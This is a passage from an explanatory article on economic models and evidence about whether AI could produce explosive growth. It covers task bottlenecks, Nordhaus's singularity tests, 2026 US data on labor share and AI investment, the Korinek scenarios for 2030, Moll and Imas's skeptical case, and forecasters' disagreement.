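| All production, constant A | Jumps to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Falls, then holds |
| All production, rising A | Keeps rising | Falls to zero | Keeps falling |
| All production, land share of 5%, steady technology growth | Rises to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Falls, then holds |
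| Making capital goods only, elasticity of one for consumer goods | Rises | Holds | Falls |
| Research only, λ/β of 1/3 | Surges, then settles slightly above the old rate | Roughly holds | Dips, then nearly recovers |

### Tasks that stay human

The main objection is that machines may never do everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed it in a 2019 model in which output requires many different tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. Each time machines take over another task, workers crowd into those that remain, so automation acts like labor-augmenting technology. When capital is plentiful:

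growth = (share of remaining human tasks automated each year)/(1 − σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year. Two centuries of automation are therefore compatible with steady growth. By the same formula, automating 10% of the remaining tasks each year would raise growth to 20% a year if capital kept up. The model supports the steady baseline only while automation continues at its old pace.

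Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, call the remaining human tasks weak links. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share x of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, or about half of all paid work, raises output by less than a fifth.

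Benjamin Jones made the same point when he reviewed Davidson's report. A combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but food became so cheap that farming shrank from about half of US output to a few percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth. Jones expects AI to follow the same pattern, with the economy coming to consist of whatever AI does badly. More self-driving cars, for example, would not shorten the trip across town.

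Davidson replied that output could rise a great deal before bottlenecks limited it. Jones had calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple income. The estimates differ because they assume different elasticities of substitution (σ). In Jones and Tonetti's formula, output rises by 35% if σ is 0.3, doubles if it is 0.5, and quadruples if it is 2/3, the value Davidson used. A quadrupling would allow about five years of 30% annual growth.

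Davidson also argued that AI systems would move beyond the first tasks they mastered. They could guide people through skilled manual work, then design and control robots to do it. Jones answered that prices would fall as soon as output rose, and that displaced professionals would resist. But he accepted that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than growth that stayed so high, and even one such decade would break the record of steady growth.

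The strength of the objection therefore depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks and whether they ever take over the last ones. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study an economy in which every task generates data that helps automate it. With a fixed capital stock, machines take over the last human tasks very slowly. Once capital can accumulate, growth explodes even though the tasks are strong complements.

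Jones and Tonetti estimate from US history that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, and that most productivity growth since 1950 came from moving more tasks to machines. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this measurement "heroic", and the result is sensitive to it. If automation was actually half as fast, the lower bound on the gap between machine and human improvement in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

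If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth in the model rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The second scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early.

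In the version that follows history, the long-run outcome depends on the last few percent of tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and the labor share falls to zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth sinks to 0.5% and the labor share rises toward 100%. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth climbs slowly toward 19% a year and the labor share stays near today's level. Jones and Tonetti fitted all three cases to the same 1950–2023 data, and their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

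## Is there any sign of a break, and what do economists now forecast?

Jones and Tonetti's three cases end very differently but look the same for 75 years, so output growth alone may give little warning of a break. William Nordhaus looked for other signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in computing make growth accelerate sharply. He modeled how an economy would behave as it approached that point and compared the result with US data.

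### Nordhaus's seven tests

The model depends on how easily information (computers, software and what they produce) can replace everything else. If consumers buy much more of it as it gets cheaper, spending moves toward the part of the economy that improves fastest, and average growth rises. If firms can use it in place of workers, they accumulate ever cheaper capital, and the supply of labor stops limiting growth. Seven tests follow:

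| Measure | Sign of an approaching explosion | US data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of information goods in output | Rises until they dominate | No |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | No, it slowed |
| Prices of investment goods relative to wages | Fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises rapidly | No |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | No |
| Capital share of income | Rises toward 100% | Yes, but slowly |
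| Information assets' share of the capital stock | Rises toward 100% | Yes, but slowly |

Five of the seven results point away from a growth explosion. The other two point toward one, but at the pace Nordhaus observed, it would not arrive until around 2100. Software and other information assets still made up only 6 or 7% of the capital stock, according to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*.

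Some of these tests are better than others. An explosion need not speed up wage growth, since wages may stagnate if machines are perfect substitutes for people. It also need not raise the capital-output ratio, which fell in the earlier examples of 30% growth. The date of 2100 is doubtful too, since a trend that leads to an explosion would probably steepen on the way. Slowing productivity growth is harder to reconcile with an approaching explosion.

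Trammell and Korinek report that updating the analysis to 2025 does not change the conclusions, citing work in progress by one of them. Capital and labor remain gross complements, growth is not rising, and other forces easily explain the modest rise in the capital share. There is also little sign of explosive growth in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where machines that build machines would first appear. They wrote this in September 2025, and US imports of AI servers have soared since.

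### The US economy in 2026

The data center boom is clear in the statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes a sharp rise in investment that has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. AI-related price increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation. The economists find much smaller effects elsewhere. AI use is spreading fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on employment look small and mixed, with some evidence of an impact on people early in their careers. Productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The economists still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

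The investment boom adds less to GDP than its size suggests. GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians count an imported server as investment and then subtract its value as an import. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. These imports equal about 1.4% of US GDP, but their net contribution to it is zero.

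The national accounts may miss part of AI's contribution. Companies often treat the cost of training a model as a current expense, although the model, like a machine, stays useful afterwards. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider effects on productivity. But such errors are very unlikely to hide growth of 10% or 20% a year.

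### Why the record-low labor share is not enough

In the second quarter of 2026 the US labor share fell to 52.8%, which Roytburg reports is the lowest since the government began measuring it in 1947. This decline is not enough to identify an AI break, because more than half of the fall from the 1947–2000 average came before ChatGPT. The headline measure was already down to 57.2% in 2010–17. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending.

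In the models, machines that can replace workers lower the labor share and raise growth together. Trammell and Korinek consider this link quite robust, apart from special cases. The return on capital also rises while capital is still scarce. An AI break should therefore appear as a lower labor share, faster growth and a higher return on capital at the same time. Growth has not changed, though. In the second quarter, output grew by 1.7% and hours worked by 0.3%.

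The return on capital is harder to interpret. With a capital-output ratio of 3, moving 4.4% of output from workers to owners raises the measured gross return by about 1.5 percentage points, whatever the cause. Firms with more market power could cause the same increase by charging higher prices, but their machines would be no more productive, so growth would not rise. Record corporate margins, at 14.9% of GDP, fit that explanation at least as well as one based on AI.

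### The range of forecasts

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected predictions of how much AI will add to annual growth. Goldman Sachs economists, for example, predicted in 2023 that it would add 1.5 percentage points, and three academic economists predicted 2.8. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) divides the collected predictions into two camps. Almost all economists expect an effect below three points a year, while people inside the AI industry expect much more, in some cases 30% growth.

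Official baselines have changed little. The Congressional Budget Office first added an AI adjustment to its productivity baseline in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In a Dallas Fed chart described by Moneywise, US output per person grows by 1.9% a year without AI and by 2.1% in the "reasonable" AI case. The chart also shows two singularity scenarios, one in which output per person rises and one in which it falls.

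Much of the disagreement among economists comes from the inputs to one formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those for which firms use AI × cost saving × labor share

Acemoglu used it in 2024, as did Aghion and Simon Bunel. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, use a similar approach for three scenarios that run to 2030. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

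| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving (logarithmic for Korinek) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

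Acemoglu's inputs multiply to 0.66% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel's to 6.8%. The results differ by a factor of ten, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario and 32% higher in the extreme one. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario is much larger than the productivity figure in the table, mainly because higher returns attract more capital.

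In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, the labor share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other jobs, such as construction. The return on capital rises because firms cannot expand the capital stock fast enough to meet demand. The 2026 data do not show this combination of changes.

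The scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities, its adoption and its effects on work. With the median answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario. These results reflect public expectations about AI and are not independent evidence about GDP. Some readers will also care that the coauthors' affiliations include the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, and that coauthor Charles Jones has been a paid employee of that company since June 30, 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article.

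Growth could exceed the "Extreme" scenario. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out important feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce the explosions in Davidson and colleagues' work. Faster discovery raises labor productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a likely lower bound. Other omissions, such as financial disruption and a fall in spending by people who lose their jobs, could slow growth.

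Models with more feedback give much higher growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes one such model, *GATE*, in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating about 50–70% of them.

### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas answer "Probably not." They accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but doubt that GDP will follow quickly. They call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a much more reasonable baseline, although they say they are not making a forecast. They leave open what might happen by 2080 or 2100. The predictions they dispute include 10–15% growth, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an economy that doubles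 every year, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas.

They argue that people should first ask how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, and only then work out the growth rate. Doubling in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growing tenfold in that time takes 16.6% a year, a rate that would make the economy a hundred times as large in 30 years. A slow start raises the rate needed later. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, doubling on schedule would take about 6% a year for the next ten.

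This arithmetic is a good check on forecasts of sustained fast growth, but it is little help in judging forecasts of a short burst. In the extreme scenario for 2030, growth reaches 15% when GDP is only 32% above its path without AI. An economy can therefore pass 10% growth long before it is ten times as rich.

Moll and Imas then concede that theory allows an explosion. A textbook growth model with automation produces one from seemingly innocuous numbers. Their objection is that several assumptions must all hold in practice:

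1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. They do not shift to goods that depend on messy jobs, human relationships or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

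The fifth assumption on the list is not always necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30% without any technical progress if machines that replace workers are cheap enough. If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 17%. But the assumptions affect one another. Automated research would speed up automation elsewhere, so the chance that both happen is higher than multiplication suggests.

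Moll and Imas end by asking why so many people in AI expect faster growth. Their main explanation is that these people extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. That may be true of some forecasters, but it does not show that their forecasts are wrong.

Moll has also bet on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The comparison is with the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Both sides accepted odds that break even at a 20% chance of such growth, but 20% is not an estimate they share.

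Even the skeptics' baseline of 4–5% growth a year is more than twice the current rate, and a decade of it would clearly break with the steady 2% trend.

### Why the disagreement persists

Debate has done little to bring the camps together. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert's stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and still did not converge. Asterisk Magazine attributes the lack of convergence to weak arguments, which leave people close to their initial beliefs.

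Meanwhile, AI has kept improving quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. They also cite METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. Costs are falling, and by some measures progress is accelerating.

This rapid progress in AI weakens any growth forecast that relies on slow improvement, which may include the superforecasters' 2.5%. It does not settle the question about GDP, because Moll and Imas also expect AI to improve rapidly, and because it does not show how quickly capable AI raises output. Growth has remained ordinary while AI capabilities have improved rapidly, and even AI industry revenue of $100 billion a year would equal only about 0.3% of US GDP.

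### How much quiet data can show

The absence of a break in the data is stronger evidence against some theories of explosive growth than others. If the explosion comes from a gradual build-up of machines, Nordhaus's measures should start to change well beforehand. Trammell and Korinek note that if it starts with automated research, the change could be nearly discontinuous, with little warning in conventional economic data.

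A small sector can also grow quickly without much visible effect on GDP growth at first. A sector that makes up 0.3% of GDP and doubles its output every year at constant prices adds only 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year, but almost five in the fifth. If its prices fall as fast as its output rises, as Benjamin Jones expects for much of what AI does, its share of GDP may never become large.

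Suppose someone gives a theory of explosive growth a 20% chance of being true. If the theory predicted a 50% chance of visible acceleration by now, seeing none would lower the theory's probability to about 11%. If it predicted only a 5% chance, the theory's probability would fall only to about 19%. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that there would certainly be no visible acceleration if the theory were false.

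Theories of a research-led takeoff are hard to test because steady growth today is consistent with both a later takeoff and no takeoff at all. Earlier evidence would have to come from research itself, such as how much faster AI improves when AI systems do more of the work. According to Carollo and colleagues, AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development, but that does not show that the feedback between AI and research is strong enough to cause explosive growth.

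Even without that feedback, data for 2026 can't distinguish between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, because they diverge almost entirely after 2027. The muted effects so far are consistent with either lasting modest change or the start of extreme change. But the scenarios have dates, so they can be tested against national accounts. A 32% gain in GDP by 2030 would be obvious, although a 1.6% gain would be hard to detect.
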